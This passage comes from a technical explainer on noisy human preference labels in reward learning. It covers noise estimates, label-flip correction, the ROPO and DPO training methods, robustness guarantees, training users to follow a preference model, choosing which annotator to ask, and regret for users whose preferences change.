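| 73.1% prefer A, and nobody errs | 60.7% | 100% |

The only way to separate these groups is to ask the same person the same question again, and this works only if they don't remember their first answer. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because someone with a strong bias also repeats themselves.

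The measured noise also depends on what the researcher assumes people are judging. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran several experiments with the delivery game and a similar space game. All participants had learned the rewards, and the researchers removed those who scored poorly on a comprehension test. In the control groups of four experiments, partial return correctly predicted 49% to 60% of answers, while decision loss predicted 56% to 73%. A researcher who assumed that people judge by partial return would therefore estimate a noise rate of 40% to 51%, while one who assumed decision loss would estimate 27% to 44% from the same answers.

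### Training on labels that may be wrong

If labels flip at random and we know the flip rate η, we can undo the effect on win rates:

P = (observed win rate − η) / (1 − 2η)

For A against B with 20% flips, this correction turns the observed 63.9% back into 73.1%. The division also magnifies random variation, so estimating P as precisely as without flips takes at least 2.8 times as many answers if η is 20%, and at least 25 times as many if it is 40%. For A against B, it takes about 3.3 and 32 times as many. A wrong value of η brings back the scale problem. If we assume η is 30% when it is actually 20%, the corrected win rate is 84.7% and the estimated gap is 0.85 instead of 0.5.

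Liang and colleagues developed a training method, ROPO, that does not correct the win rates but limits the influence of suspicious labels. It modifies DPO, in which each comparison pushes the model toward the response the user preferred. In DPO, the push is strongest when the model is confident that the label is wrong. This is useful if the model is mistaken, but harmful if the label is. ROPO reduces the push in these cases. A parameter α controls how much, and at α = 10 the weights are:

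| How far the model scores the rejected response above the preferred one | Weight in DPO | Weight in ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

ROPO also alternates between training the model and discarding the comparisons that fit it worst. DPO's loss is a poor way to choose which comparisons to discard. With 30% flips and users who prefer the better response only 60% of the time, the loss is certain to separate a correct label from a flipped one only when the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. A half-trained model is unlikely to be that accurate.

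In tests with two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% when the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels. Random flips are the easiest kind of error to detect. A bias toward long answers would produce labels that are consistent with each other, so a filter like ROPO's would tend to keep them. It might also discard the honest answers of a minority with different tastes.

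Ordinary training can also withstand random flips. Im and Li prove a guarantee for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. In their setting, prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and each cluster has a different correct response. The guarantee applies after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, instead of assuming that training runs until it converges. With N labels, it holds with high probability for flip rates up to

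1/2 − order of ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Below this limit, the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong response is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the dimension of the representation and c is a constant. For d = 512, the exponential is about 0.00004 at γ = 0.5 but 0.47 at γ = 0.125, so the guarantee says little about loosely concentrated data.

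The number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²). Raising the flip rate η from 20% to 40% therefore takes at least nine times as many labels, and halving γ takes at least four times as many. Consistent with this, Llama-3.1-8B stayed accurate up to a higher flip rate in tests on a dataset where the two clusters were farther apart.

This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' proof that DPO is not noise-tolerant, because their theorem concerns the predicted probabilities, which flips pull toward 50%, while Im and Li count only how often the model prefers the wrong response. A flip rate below 50% never moves a probability across 50%, so with enough data the model still learns the correct order of the responses, but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

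Im and Li leave noise-aware methods such as ROPO to future work. Their guarantee covers only random flips and Bradley–Terry uncertainty, not consistent bias.

### Training users and changing the question

A designer can try to change how users judge so that they fit the assumed model, rather than look for a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to a control group or to a group encouraged to judge by either partial return or decision loss. They tried three interventions: displaying the relevant number beside each path, teaching people to calculate it, and rewording the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

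The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule, in the control group and after each intervention:

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
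| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The six increases were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the two small decreases were not. But the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because most groups had only nine or ten people and the tests treated all answers as independent, although each person gave up to 50.

Displaying the number requires knowing the true rewards, so it only shows what is possible. Training and rewording are practical. Rewording takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", to make them consider both the reward and where the path ended. The answers instead moved significantly toward decision loss.

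The system did not always learn better when people's answers matched the assumed model more closely. People trained to use partial return followed it much more consistently, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving than the rewards learned from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to partial return's problems with identifying the right rewards.

The trained users did not fully accept the rule either. Those trained to use partial return rated it 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained to use decision loss rated it 6.3. Training people to follow a rule they only half agree with makes their answers more predictable but perhaps less informative about what they want.

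Training can also tire people. People who learned to calculate decision loss and then had to learn a new game found it harder to stay focused than those who learned partial return. This may explain why their answers did not change. However, the control group was already following decision loss fairly closely.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the most reliable one is not always the most informative. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues study a system that is given each person's temperature and assumes they all share the same utilities. Before each question, the system calculates whose answer is expected to improve its estimate the most, then asks that person.

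As before, the size of a gap is hard to estimate from answers that are almost certain or almost random. For a true gap of 0.5, the approximate number of answers needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1 is:

| Temperature | Error rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 57 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 127 |
| 1 | 37.8% | 426 |

The best person to ask about this pair errs about 8% of the time. The ideal temperature is proportional to the gap.

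Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations with three features and 21 people, ranging from one who answered at random to one with a temperature of 0.25. Over 100 questions, it estimated the utilities better than always asking the most reliable person, asking someone at random, or always asking the person with a temperature of 1. It first asked reliable people, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, then asked less reliable people to learn how much each feature mattered.

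These results measure the accuracy of the estimated utilities, not regret. If the system only has to choose between A and B, the most reliable person is always the best to ask, since a single answer from someone who never errs is enough. Less reliable people become useful when the system needs to know how much better one option is, for example when the better option changes from round to round and the system has to choose one for all rounds.

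The method also depends heavily on knowing the temperatures. If someone's temperature is 0.2 but the system uses 0.5, it will estimate a true gap of 0.5 as 1.25. One could measure each person's temperature using questions with known payoffs, but the temperature may be different for other questions, as with long and short answers.

### Users without stable preferences

All these remedies assume that the user has fixed utilities. Some people change their minds for no clear reason, or give different answers when the same questions come in a different order. For such users, regret has no obvious benchmark. Suppose a user values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0 in the morning and at 0, 0.5 and 1 in the evening. Every fixed option averages 0.5, while choosing A in the morning and C in the evening averages 1. The best fixed option is therefore too weak a benchmark, as it was for the two options that swapped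 utilities every round.

One way to define regret for such a user is to treat the user at each moment as a separate player in a game. Each player has the user's utilities and beliefs at that moment and chooses only the system's next action. In equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their action, given what the others will do. Regret is the sum of the losses from departing from this equilibrium at the moments that actually occur. If the user's utilities stay fixed and they revise their beliefs consistently, this definition reduces to ordinary regret, calculated using the user's own beliefs.

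Under this definition, a user's earlier self has reason to welcome learning more about what is good for them, and the system should help them learn it, but the earlier self has reason to resist a change in the utilities themselves. The definition therefore favors whichever self acts first. If the morning user can commit the system to presenting A all day, they will, and the evening user will get nothing they value.

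The guarantee also requires that the system can model the user's beliefs accurately, which may be impossible for a real person. A second condition, which could limit the damage when the model fails, compares the system with a cautious baseline policy. Both run until some event occurs, such as the arrival of a better system, and then both switch to the best available policy. The system meets the condition if its expected utility is at least as high as the baseline's, whatever the event. The comparison includes the period after the event because a system could otherwise do well in the short run while permanently destroying future options.

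Meeting this condition is easier than finding the best option, since a system that doesn't understand the user can follow the baseline. Whether a useful system can satisfy both conditions is an open question. The system could test its predictions of the user's answers on a random sample of questions, but this could never rule out the user changing their mind after hearing one more argument.
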